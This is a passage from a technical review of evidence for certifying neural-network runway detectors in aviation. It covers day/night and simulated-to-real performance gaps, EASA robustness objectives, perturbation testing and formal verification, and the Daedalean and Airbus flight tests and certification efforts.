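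Four networks each learned from about 45,000 images taken in one condition, and a fifth learned from all of them. The table gives the squared-error loss (lower is better) on about 6,600 test images per condition.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
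| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Changing from one daytime condition to another usually reduces performance only slightly, but a network trained by day is useless at night, and vice versa. The pattern of bright pixels changes between day and night. The brightest pixels are probably painted markings by day and runway lights at night. Lower overall brightness cannot be the whole explanation, because every image has the same average brightness.

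Missing data explains only part of the problem. The network trained on night images still has a loss of 21.6 at night, far higher than the other networks' losses in the conditions they were trained on. Adding daytime images reduces this to 15.7, so some of what the network learns from them helps at night. The same mixture raises the loss on overcast images from 1.2 to 2.7, and an average over all four conditions would hide both effects.

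The loss is hard to interpret in terms of safety because it combines metres and degrees. If it is the sum of the two mean squared errors, the typical (root-mean-square) sideways error is at most the square root of the loss. For the network trained on all conditions, this upper limit is about 4 metres at night and 1.9 metres in the afternoon. For the afternoon network at night, the limit is 8.3 metres.

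The experiment used a single runway, so it cannot show whether the mixed network would work with the lights or surroundings of other runways. Even the good daytime scores may depend on features of that runway, because the training and test images come from the same place and simulator. The images are also tiny. A runway detector on approach works from thousands or millions of pixels, including details that the shrinking destroys. The shrinking, rather than darkness, may cause some of the loss at night, so the size of that loss does not carry over to a full-scale detector.

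### From rendered images to real ones

Chigot and colleagues tested how well a runway detector trained on simulated images works on real ones. Their detector, Faster R-CNN, had already been trained to recognise everyday objects in real photographs. They trained it further on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, on 10,000 simulated X-Plane images from 199 airports, or on both. They then tested it on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night-time images from eight airports that were not in any of the training sets.

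When all the rendered images showed daytime, training on them alone gave a score of 59.0, about the same as the 58.6 from real images alone. The rendered set had ten times as many images and airports, so the similar scores don't mean that a rendered image is as useful as a real one. Training on both sets gave 65.3, which shows that each contributes something the other lacks.

The team then replaced half of the rendered images with night scenes. No training set contained a real image taken at night. The scores are average precision, out of 100, over the same range of overlap thresholds.

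| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Rendered only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with feature alignment | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The last row uses a method called CARE. It adds a penalty to the training error when the network represents real and rendered runways differently:

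total error = detection error + 0.1 × alignment error

CARE had the best scores, but its lead over simple mixing was less than one point. With only eight test airports, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The drop from 58.6 to 15.2 agrees with the GE experiment. Because the two experiments used different networks, images and tasks, their agreement makes it much more likely that networks trained on daytime images generally fail at night. Training on rendered night scenes recovers much of the loss, but the best detector still scores 24 points lower at night than by day.

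The study doesn't show how much of the recovery comes from the night scenes themselves, because it gives no night score for a detector trained on rendered daytime images. The rendered set also added 180 airports, and that variety alone might have helped. One more test of the detectors the team had already trained would separate the two explanations.

These results look more favourable to X-Plane than those of LARD 2.0, where the detector trained on X-Plane images did badly on every other source. Acubed also found that a network trained only on X-Plane images did "surprisingly well" on real ones, though it gave no figures. The studies used different detectors and versions of the images. Chigot and colleagues suggest that their detector succeeded because it had earlier been trained on real photographs. A developer can't assume the same result for another network without testing it on real images.

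### Measuring the gap without a detector

Some researchers try to measure directly how realistic rendered images are. A common method passes real and rendered images through a general-purpose network and measures the distance between the statistics of the resulting numbers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that this distance depends on the chosen network and the sample of images. A small distance also does not guarantee that the rendered images cover the full variety of real ones.

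PASS simulates approaches at six runways and can vary the light and weather, or add a flock of birds, while keeping the flight path the same. The team's only real images for comparison came from LARD and online videos. Most had unknown camera settings and positions, so the team could not match each rendered image with a real one from the same place.

Their measure instead sorts scenes into coastal, desert, mountain and urban categories. For each rendered image, a program checks whether it is closer to real images of its own category than to those of each other category. The image passes if it is closer to its own category in at least two of the three comparisons, and the score is the share of images that pass.

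This is a weak test, since an image placed at random would pass about half the time. A rendered desert can resemble real deserts overall and still have runway paint that is too clean or edges that are too sharp, and a detector might rely on those details. Zhu and colleagues do not present the measure as a safety threshold, and they write that testing a detector on both real and rendered images gives more direct evidence. Chigot and colleagues provided such evidence.

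### Fog, rain and snow

There are far fewer public results for bad weather than for night. Chigot and colleagues postponed work on snow and fog because both are harder to photograph and to render. The 2026 study of runtime monitors covers only clear daylight and fully visible runways, as does LARD 2.0. *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) introduced AIRLAD, a dataset that includes bad weather, but both the landing and the weather are simulated.

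The best recent figures come from *Joint airport runway segmentation and line detection* (2025), whose network marks the runway's area and its edge lines. The predicted area overlapped the true one by 97.1% overall, and by 95.1% to 96.6% across different airports, night, smog and mountains. This is a far smaller loss than in the experiments above. The overlap for the edge lines was only 62.6% overall, but the lines matter more for guidance than the area in a system like Daedalean's, which estimates height from the angle between the runway's sides.

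An infrared camera can add information when visible light is poor. The same network was tested on RDD5000, a set of visible and infrared runway images introduced in *Real time runway detection using dual modal fusion*. *Multimodal sensor image enhancement for runway detection under low visibility* (2025) reports that combining images from different sensors improves detection. However, a developer who adds a second sensor needs a new ODD and new training data, and has another set of failures to analyse.

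### Whether synthetic results count as evidence

EASA prefers real test images but allows some use of synthetic ones. The FAA has funded research on rendered images, including the GE experiment, but its research reports are not policy. Chen and colleagues describe X-Plane as FAA-certified and mention its use for flight instruction. Approval for pilot training would not show that the images are realistic enough to test a network, because a person can recognise a runway in a crude picture.

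A developer who relies on rendered tests therefore has to show that they predict real performance. One way would be to fly real approaches at several airports, render the same poses and compare the detector's errors image by image. If the errors are similar in size and occur in the same places, this supports using rendered tests for those conditions. Agreement on clear days would be weak evidence for fog, which the simulator draws by a different method, so the developer would also need some real flights in fog. Zhu and colleagues say that data from their own simulator cannot replace validation with real flights.

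## Testing and proving robustness to image disturbances

In service, sensor noise, motion blur, raindrops and dirt on the lens disturb a camera's images. To test robustness, developers disturb an image by a known amount and check whether the detector's output is still accurate enough. They use formal verification to try to prove that the output stays within tolerance for every disturbance in a stated set.

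### EASA's stability and robustness objectives

EASA separates stability from robustness. A stable model gives nearly the same output despite ordinary fluctuations in the input, while a robust model copes with adverse conditions. In runway detection, for example, sensor noise would be an ordinary fluctuation, and snow or fog would be an adverse condition. Galibert and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC standards tend to call both properties robustness.

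| Objective | What the developer must do | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Retrain from different random weights and compare the detectors |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the ODD | Add noise to images from every distance and kind of light |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test fog, out-of-distribution images and adversarial cases |
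| LM-16 | Confirm that verification is complete | Check that the stability tests reached the whole ODD |
| IMP-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft has not harmed the model's properties | Compare corner positions before and after rounding the weights |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Verify stability and robustness again after conversion | Run the noisy and foggy images through the converted model |

Under LM-16, the performance tests should also cover all pairs of ODD parameters, a modest demand compared with covering every combination.

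As with corner accuracy, EASA sets no figure for how much noise a runway detector must tolerate. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, also lists robustness to disturbed and unexpected inputs among the properties that need evidence. It leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

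### What local robustness means

Let *x*₀ be an image, *y* the true position of the runway in it, and Ω(*x*₀) the set of all disturbed versions of the image that the developer wants to consider. The detector *f* is locally robust at *x*₀ if

error(*f*(*x*), *y*) ≤ τ for every *x* in Ω(*x*₀)

For a detector that outputs corners, the error could be the largest distance in pixels between a predicted corner and the true one, and τ the tolerance. For boxes, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use the overlap with the true box. The box in which the detector has most confidence must overlap the true one by at least a threshold *t*, whatever the disturbance:

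min over *x* in Ω(*x*₀) of overlap(*f*(*x*), *y*) ≥ *t*

The definition assumes that the disturbance doesn't move the runway within the image. A change in brightness doesn't move it, but if vibration shifts the whole image, the tester has to shift the label too.

This robustness property is local because it concerns one image and its close variants, so a detector could be robust at 10,000 test images and still fail at the next one.

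### Natural and adversarial disturbances

Natural disturbances come from the camera, the weather and the surroundings. Galibert and colleagues note that engineers can sort them by level, from pixels to objects, scenes and scenarios. Noise changes pixels, worn paint changes an object, and a vehicle on the runway changes the scene. Disturbances at the higher levels are harder to express as a formula.

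An adversarial example is an image with small changes chosen to make the network fail. Random tests seldom find such changes. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 × 128 crop, with all weights equal in size. If each pixel changes by the same small amount in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel. If each pixel instead changes in the direction that increases the output, the effects add up, and the output moves about √16,384 = 128 times as far. Real networks are more complex than a weighted sum, but the same effect makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples.

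Durand and colleagues think adversarial attacks are unlikely to affect how images form at an airport, but they would still test robustness to small changes because these can occur in normal operation. EASA's definition of adversarial test cases goes beyond deliberate attacks to include any case that does not come from the requirements but might upset the expected behaviour. A certification case therefore needs requirements and test results for natural disturbances within the ODD, as well as adversarial cases to look for weaknesses that the requirements missed. EASA covers information security, which would include protecting the camera's data from an intruder, in a separate part of its guidance.

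### How to run a perturbation test

1. Choose a disturbance and write it as a formula. A change in brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, and motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along the direction of motion.
2. Set the range of severity from what can happen in flight. During an exposure of 5 milliseconds, an aircraft pitching at 5 degrees a second turns by 0.025 degrees. With a focal length of 2,500 pixels, this smears the image by about one pixel, so a tester might try blurs of up to three.
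3. Set the tolerance from the guidance error that the landing system can accept.
4. Disturb images from all parts of the ODD in small steps and record the detector's error at each step.
5. Report the share of images that stay within tolerance at each severity, separately for each range of distance, type of light and runway.

Step 3 requires a conversion between pixels and metres. At a distance *Z* from the threshold, with focal length *f* in pixels and height *h*, geometry gives

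sideways error = *Z*Δ*u*/*f*

error along the runway ≈ *Z*²Δ*v*/(*fh*)

where Δ*u* and Δ*v* are the sideways and vertical errors in the image. The table assumes a focal length of 2,500 pixels, a known camera tilt and a 3-degree descent to a point 305 metres beyond the threshold.

| Distance to threshold | Height | One pixel sideways | One pixel vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) | 45 m | 0.2 m | 2.7 m |
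| 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) | 210 m | 1.5 m | 26 m |

Suppose the system may misplace the threshold by at most 3 metres sideways. The tolerance is then 13 pixels at 0.3 nautical miles but only 2 pixels at 2 nautical miles. If the developer allowed 10 pixels at every distance, a detector could pass at 2 nautical miles while placing the centre of a 30-metre-wide runway almost at its edge.

These are pixels in the camera's image, but Daedalean's extractor receives a crop rescaled to 128 pixels across. If the crop is three times as wide as a 30-metre threshold, it spans 90 metres at any distance, so each of its pixels represents 0.7 metres and the 3-metre limit is about four pixels. A tolerance in pixels therefore means little unless the developer says which image it refers to.

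A tester can easily try every plausible brightness in small steps, but several disturbances can combine in too many ways to test them all. Durand and colleagues recommend a statistical verifier, which treats the detector as a black box and concentrates tests where they are most informative about failures. It then fits a simpler model to the results to estimate the overall probability of failure. Its developers demonstrated it on a simulated vision-based landing. The estimate depends on the simpler model being accurate between the tested points, so the verifier could miss a small, isolated region of failures.

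### MLEAP's findings on methods and tools

Galibert and colleagues published the MLEAP project's comparison of how suitable different types of methods are for checking stability and robustness. One type, empirical methods, includes field trials and expert judgement of the outputs.

| Task | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
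| Stability of the trained model | Usable, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring corner cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Usable alongside statistical tests |
| Proving which outputs the model can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large problems | Need human intervention | Feasible by sampling | Feasible locally |

Many software libraries calculate statistical measures of robustness, but few help the developer assemble the right test data. Most formal tools are still academic, though a few industrial products are starting to appear. One comes from Numalis, a project partner that therefore had a commercial interest in the assessment.

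Galibert and colleagues found that, except for some models with few inputs, engineers can mostly prove only local properties. They recommend combining methods to cover as much of the input space as practical. They tried the methods on the project's aviation examples, none of which involves runways, and on examples from space, cars and healthcare.

### How a formal proof covers every disturbance

A formal verifier calculates limits on the output for the whole set of disturbed images at once. One of the simplest techniques, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Consider a toy network that receives the brightness of two pixels and outputs the position of a runway edge, in pixels:

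*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁ + 0.5)

position = 10*h*₁ + 5*h*₂

For *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, *h*₁ is 0.2, *h*₂ is 0.3 and the position is 3.5. If noise can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. *h*₁ is lowest when *x*₁ is lowest and *x*₂ highest, so it lies between 0 and 0.4. By the same reasoning, *h*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
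3. The position lies between 10 × 0 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5 = 6.5.

The edge therefore cannot move by more than 3 pixels for any noise within the limits. No finite number of tests on individual disturbed images could establish this.

If the tolerance were 2 pixels, the proof would fail even though the network meets the requirement. *h*₁ is highest exactly when *h*₂ is lowest, so the actual position varies only between 2.5 and 4.5. Interval bound propagation ignores this link and combines extremes that cannot occur together. A failed proof therefore does not show that a network is unstable. With noise of up to 0.05, the calculated range narrows to between 2 and 5, which is enough to prove the 2-pixel tolerance.

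Such overestimates tend to grow from layer to layer. A tighter method called CROWN tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, so opposing effects can cancel. In the toy network it would find the true range. Other tools, called solvers, turn the network's calculations into constraints and search for a disturbed image that breaks the tolerance. If they find one, the developer can test or train on it as an adversarial example. EASA suggests adding such images to the data and retraining, although the developer would then have to redo any proofs.

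### From box coordinates to overlap

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, use a standard tool to calculate a range for each of a box's four coordinates. These ranges don't directly show whether the box still overlaps the runway enough, so the researchers then calculate the lowest overlap that any box within those ranges could have.

Suppose the true box is 40 by 40 pixels and each predicted side lies within 4 pixels of the true one. A simple approach applies interval arithmetic to every operation in the overlap formula. The area shared with the true box is at least 32 × 32 = 1,024 square pixels, and the predicted box's area is at most 48 × 48 = 2,304. Combining these gives

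1,024 / (1,600 + 2,304 − 1,024) = 36%

But a box of 48 by 48 pixels cannot share only 1,024 square pixels with the true one. Cohen and colleagues avoid this contradiction by using the fact that moving any one side closer to its true position never reduces the overlap. The worst box must therefore have every side at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 combinations to check. Here the worst box is the smallest one, with an overlap of 1,024/1,600 = 64%. The exact calculation therefore proves that the box is stable at a threshold of 50%, which the simple calculation does not.

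### Results on runway images

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. They shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels. Their detector had three convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, followed by three fully connected ones. They used CROWN to bound the box coordinates, and the table gives the share of boxes they proved would keep at least 50% overlap.

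| Disturbance | Size | Simple overlap calculation | Exact overlap calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

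The exact calculation makes a large difference and takes negligible time compared with bounding the coordinates. When the team used basic interval bound propagation instead of CROWN, they could not prove any box stable.

However, the disturbances are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ordinary 8-bit camera records brightness in steps of about 0.004. Noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of a step, so it could not change any pixel in such a camera's picture. The brightness results cover changes of one or two steps, whereas a cloud passing in front of the sun can change the picture far more. The noise and brightness percentages are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests they come from only 36 images.

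Along one landing approach, the bounds were worst when the aircraft was far away, plausibly because a distant runway has a small box and even a small error removes much of its overlap. Cohen and colleagues call the detector a "toy model" and suggest improving it by including the bounds in its training. They leave open at what distance a detector should be stable, and with what threshold. A developer would have to settle both before any such proof could count as evidence.

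A landing system also needs a proof for the network that locates points on the runway inside the crop. Cohen and colleagues compare their results with those of Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), who verified such a network. The table shows the largest disturbance at which each team proved every tested case stable.

| Disturbance | Box detector | Key-point network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 |
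| Brightness | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Cohen and colleagues propose taking the smaller number in each row as the limit for the whole system, a combination they call naive. It has a serious gap, because a box can meet the 50% threshold and still move by several pixels, which changes the crop that the key-point network receives. A proof about noise in a fixed crop does not cover a crop that has moved. To close the gap, a developer would have to include every crop the box detector could produce in the key-point network's set of disturbances.

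The more recent *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface such as a runway changes when the camera moves. One of its test networks, trained on LARD, decides only whether an image contains a runway. The researchers had to shrink the training images to 32 by 32 pixels so that current verification methods could handle the network. They counted a runway as present if it covered more than 25 pixels and absent if it covered less than one, and ignored images in between.

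This makes the task much easier than detecting a runway in flight. Shrinking Daedalean's camera image from 4,096 pixels to 32 along its longer side would reduce a 30-metre-wide runway two nautical miles away from about 20 pixels across to less than a fifth of a pixel.

### A certified position estimate from camera geometry

Proofs about disturbed copies of an image do not show that a system finds the runway in new scenes. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) approach this problem by defining a runway mathematically as two straight border lines of known position and length. The aircraft's state is its pitch and its position along, across and above the runway. Each pixel in the camera image is either 0 or 1.

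A pinhole camera model then determines exactly which pixels the lines occupy for any state. Santa Cruz and Shoukry write this model as a neural network whose weights they choose by hand, so that they can analyse it with verification tools. The system works as follows:

1. It divides all possible states into small regions.
2. For each region, it calculates in advance every pixel that the runway could occupy. This gives a mask that removes everything else from the image.
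3. In flight, it applies the masks and checks whether the remaining pixels form lines that a runway could produce from that region. The regions that pass contain the aircraft's possible states.
4. An ordinary trained network also estimates the state. If its estimate lies within the possible states, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the centre of the possible states.

The error bound depends on the size of the regions. If a single region of radius δ remains and the aircraft is inside it, the region's centre is wrong by at most δ in each coordinate, and any other estimate inside the region is wrong by at most 2δ. Halving δ halves the bound but creates 16 times as many regions, because the state has four coordinates. The guarantee does not depend on the trained network, so the network can be any size.

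Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on an experimental rig with event-based cameras, which record changes in brightness and so produce images made up mostly of edges. The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that other objects neither touch the pixels around the runway nor resemble a runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that this assumption is safer when the runway's geometry is more intricate, but here the geometry is only two lines, and a parallel taxiway could look much the same. Their model also lets other objects add bright pixels but not hide the runway's own, so it does not cover snow or fog that obscures an edge. The state leaves out roll and yaw, which both change during a real approach.

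### What a partial proof is worth

Durand and colleagues reject formal verifiers for certification because the tools are slow and do not scale to real aerospace models. Image size is a further difficulty, since Daedalean's camera produces images with nearly 190 times as many pixels as those Cohen and colleagues verified. Durand and colleagues also object that most tools deal with pixel noise and miss more meaningful changes. The proofs for brightness and contrast partly address this objection, but they cover only very small changes.

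Even with better tools, an engineer who wants to prove that a detector finds every runway in fog must first define the set of all foggy runway images. A verifier could work with a formula that fades each pixel towards grey with distance, but that formula would leave out patchy fog, headlights shining through fog and drops on the lens. The proof would also need a definition of "a runway" in terms of pixels, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry have only because they reduce the runway to two lines. EASA calls formal methods promising for its robustness objective but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations.

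The argument for still using formal proofs is that proving part of the problem reduces the number of tests needed. This argument is strongest for noise. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and testing every combination of just their highest and lowest values would take 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ images. Brightness has a single setting, so testing it in small steps gives nearly the same assurance as a proof. At present, though, the limits proven for noise are too small to matter in flight.

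Formal methods may be useful sooner for checking that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not changed it. The disturbances here are rounding errors, which are tiny. EASA expects developers to need specific verification methods for this under IMP-06, and gives formal methods as its example.

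## Flight tests and products put forward for approval

Proofs and image tests leave out the lens, the aircraft's computer, the runway database and the display, but a flight test covers them all together with the network. The most detailed public account of flight-testing a runway detector is still the one covering Daedalean's flights for the FAA in Florida on 31 March 2021.

### The Florida flights

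A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew an experimental Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing. Two FAA staff on board watched the output on a tablet. They checked whether the drawn outline matched the runway, how far away the system detected the runway, and whether the system then lost track of it. The guidance went only to displays and never steered the aircraft.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the system was unfinished. Its graphics processor was slower than the one planned, and the check for out-of-distribution images was switched off because it was not ready.

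| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Conditions | Result in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Daytime, clear | Good, but two brief losses of the runway in deliberate sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Daytime, clear | Two good, two without guidance |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Low sun, severe glare | Good, but distance and height slightly too low on the first |
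| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Around sunset | Guidance began at 1.4 nautical miles, later at just over 1 |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | One by day, one in near darkness | Good by day, no detection in near darkness |

Seven approaches were to two runways that the network had not seen in training, and five of the seven went well. Both runways are at Vero Beach, so the flights tested the system at only one new airport.

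### What went wrong and why

The system briefly lost the runway because its slow computer ran the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between detections, the system estimated the runway's position from the camera's rotation. With a focal length of 2,500 pixels, a gentle turn of 3 degrees a second moves the runway about 180 pixels across the image in 1.4 seconds. At the planned six pictures a second, the runway would move about 22 pixels between detections.

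On the two failed approaches to Vero Beach 12L, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system failed to lock on to the right one. In the version that assists a pilot, Daedalean addresses this by having the system show all the runways it finds and ask the pilot to confirm one. An aircraft without a pilot would need another solution.

The error in distance and height at Vero Beach 12R came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database. For example, if the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, every distance estimate is 6% too short, or about 115 metres at one nautical mile. Height estimates are too low by the same proportion, so the estimated angle of descent is still right.

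At dusk, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure left its pictures dark. Raising the exposure limit from 5 to 20 milliseconds would let in four times as much light but also make any motion blur four times as long.

The FAA pilots said that in the evening the system did not detect a runway they could see. But Balduzzi and colleagues describe useful guidance on the last approach to Sebastian, when the runway was barely visible. The pilots may have meant the final landing at Melbourne, where the system detected nothing. The ODD requires the sun to be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, so the approaches during and after sunset were outside it. The system still gave guidance on some of them, which is a fault even if the guidance was good, because the developer's evidence does not cover those conditions.

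### How accurate the guidance was

Balduzzi and colleagues published plots and videos of the approaches, but no average error for the campaign. The clearest figure is for the first approach, where the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. Daedalean measured the glide slope from a point 1,000 metres beyond the threshold, so 0.3 degrees is about 24 metres of height at 1.9 nautical miles from the threshold and 8 metres at 0.3 nautical miles.

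The GPS track used as the reference had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so near the end of the approach it was too coarse to show whether the guidance was within 0.3 degrees. A developer who wants to claim an accuracy of a few metres needs a better reference, such as satellite positions corrected by a surveyed ground station.

Balduzzi and colleagues also argue that if the outline looks right on the screen and the database is correct, the calculated pose must be right. This holds only for large errors, because an observer would not notice a one-pixel error, which changes the calculated distance a lot when the aircraft is far from the runway.

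### Two versions of the same flights

The summary gives 18 approaches, but the appendix has plots for 20. The extra two are almost certainly the final landings at Melbourne, one on each flight. The appendix lists eleven approaches for the first flight and nine for the second, while the main text implies the reverse. The appendix seems to have swapped the flights, since the failures it lists for the second flight match those the main text describes for the first.

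If so, the main text leaves out two more failures from the evening flight: the system briefly lost the runway, and on one approach it never locked on to it.

A more important conflict between the main text and the appendix concerns the two failed approaches to Vero Beach 12L. According to the main text, the system detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. According to the appendix, it locked on to something outside the runway on one approach and gave wrong guidance, and the other failure was similar. The difference matters because Daedalean rates wrong guidance as more serious than no guidance in its hazard assessment. Balduzzi and colleagues add that the newer system, with its out-of-distribution check on, easily detects this situation. The check was off in Florida, so they presumably tried the newer system on the recorded images.

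### Airbus's automatic landings

Some airliners can already land themselves, but only with the most precise type of Instrument Landing System. According to Acubed, fewer than 100 of the nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use have one. In June 2018, Airbus began its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) to develop automation that does not need such a system. The project's first automatic take-off used image recognition on the aircraft instead of radio beams.

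Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports more than 500 test flights, about 450 of which only collected video. Six flights tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each, for a total of 30 landings. Airbus calls the result a world first for a commercial aircraft.

Unlike the Florida flights, these landings tested what happens when an automatic system follows the guidance. An error then moves the aircraft, which changes the next picture and so the next estimate. A steady error or a delay can build up, which a pilot flying by eye would prevent. But the announcement does not report guidance errors, list the airports or weather conditions, or give the number of times the crew had to take over. Outsiders can conclude that automatic landing with a camera is possible, but they cannot tell how reliably it worked.

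Acubed's Wayfinder team, which worked on ATTOL, published more about its network, though the results come mainly from simulated images. A single network draws the boxes and directly estimates the distance and the sideways and vertical deviations. It found runways from several miles away, and its distance estimates were typically within a few percent. The deviation estimates were less accurate. Acubed considers even 0.1 degrees a large error, because the glide slope range is only 0.7 degrees either way. By that standard, the 0.3-degree tolerance in Florida is loose.

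The Wayfinder design is also harder to check by eye, because its network directly outputs a deviation that can't be drawn as an outline on the picture, as Daedalean's six numbers can.

### Flights since 2025

Little of the newer public evidence concerns runways. In 2025, Daedalean and the equipment maker Moog flew a Bell OH-58 helicopter that navigated automatically without GPS. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a sponsored article, describes how the system found a landing site, sent it to the flight computer and made a precision landing. The sites were marked with printed patterns similar to QR codes, which are much easier to recognise than a worn runway. The article describes the landings as far more accurate than GPS approaches, whose errors can exceed 5 metres, but gives no measurements.

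Ryan reported in September 2026 on demonstrations of cockpit AI in Cologne. Neither these demonstrations nor the helicopter flights have led to a published set of runway approaches comparable to the Florida set.

### What a flight test can establish

The Florida flights were useful mainly because they revealed faults outside the network. Tests on stored images would not have shown that the computer was too slow in a turn, and a test set with correct runway widths would have hidden the database error. A flight also tests how the system handles vibration and real glare, and whether its connection to the cockpit display works.

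Flights are good at finding common faults but not rare ones. If a fault affects one approach in ten, 18 independent approaches have an 85% chance of revealing it. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is under 2%.

Rare conditions are a separate problem because a test team cannot schedule them. Two flights on one spring day in Florida could not include snow or freezing fog.

Daedalean stored the images and the system's outputs from its flights, so engineers can run a new version of the network on the same approaches. However, the aircraft in the recording follows its original path whatever the new version outputs, so a replay cannot show how an autopilot would react to those outputs.

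### PilotEye and the wait for a first approval

PilotEye, which detects other aircraft rather than runways, has the best-documented certification application of any learned vision system. It uses Daedalean's neural networks. Avidyne announced it in 2021 as an extra pair of eyes for pilots, and that December applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft type. Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* gives the assurance level as C, with the FAA leading and EASA validating the work at the same time.

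The expected date has slipped repeatedly. Avidyne's founder, Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the original target at some risk. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and the sponsored AIN article gave the end of 2025.

AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reports that PilotEye had passed two of the four audits by autumn 2025, and that the third was due to start that summer. In conventional software projects, the first two audits cover the plans and the development, and the third covers verification. If PilotEye's audits followed this pattern, the authorities had not yet finished judging the test evidence, which is the hardest part for a neural network.

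The drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025 and announced on 5 January 2026 that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). Its chief executive, quoted in ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), plans to use Daedalean's technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones while continuing the civil work. Military products do not need a civil certificate, so Destinus may have less reason to finish a slow certification project, although it has not said it will drop PilotEye.

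*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still included PilotEye among the AI products for general aviation in September 2026. As far as the public record shows, neither authority had approved PilotEye by early December, five years after the application. The same is true of Ailumina Vista, Daedalean's version for helicopters.

AOPA wrote in 2025 that no authority had certified any safety-critical AI in civil aviation, and no later approval of a learned vision system is on record. The FAA has an agreement with Collins Aerospace on the company's cruise-level adviser, but that network does not interpret images and its failure would do little harm. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve runway-overrun warning systems first, then traffic detection.

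### Optional equipment and functions a flight relies on

A runway detector could reach the cockpit sooner as optional equipment. The FAA has a category for this, Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment, and one aim of the Florida project was to inform the agency's requirements for neural networks in that category. The flight has to be safe without the device, and the operator gets no credit for carrying it. For example, having a runway detector on board would not allow a pilot to attempt a landing in worse visibility.

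A developer has much less to prove when the detector is optional equipment for a pilot who can see the runway. If it missed the runway on one approach in 100, the misses would be a nuisance. If an aircraft relied on the same detector after its pilot had collapsed, one emergency landing in 100 could end in a crash. Optional equipment is still dangerous if it gives wrong guidance, because a pilot may trust the display.

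The boundary is less clear in practice. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022) describes the landing system as both non-required equipment and a backup for a GPS outage. A pilot who follows the display after losing GPS is relying on it, even if it is legally classed as non-required.

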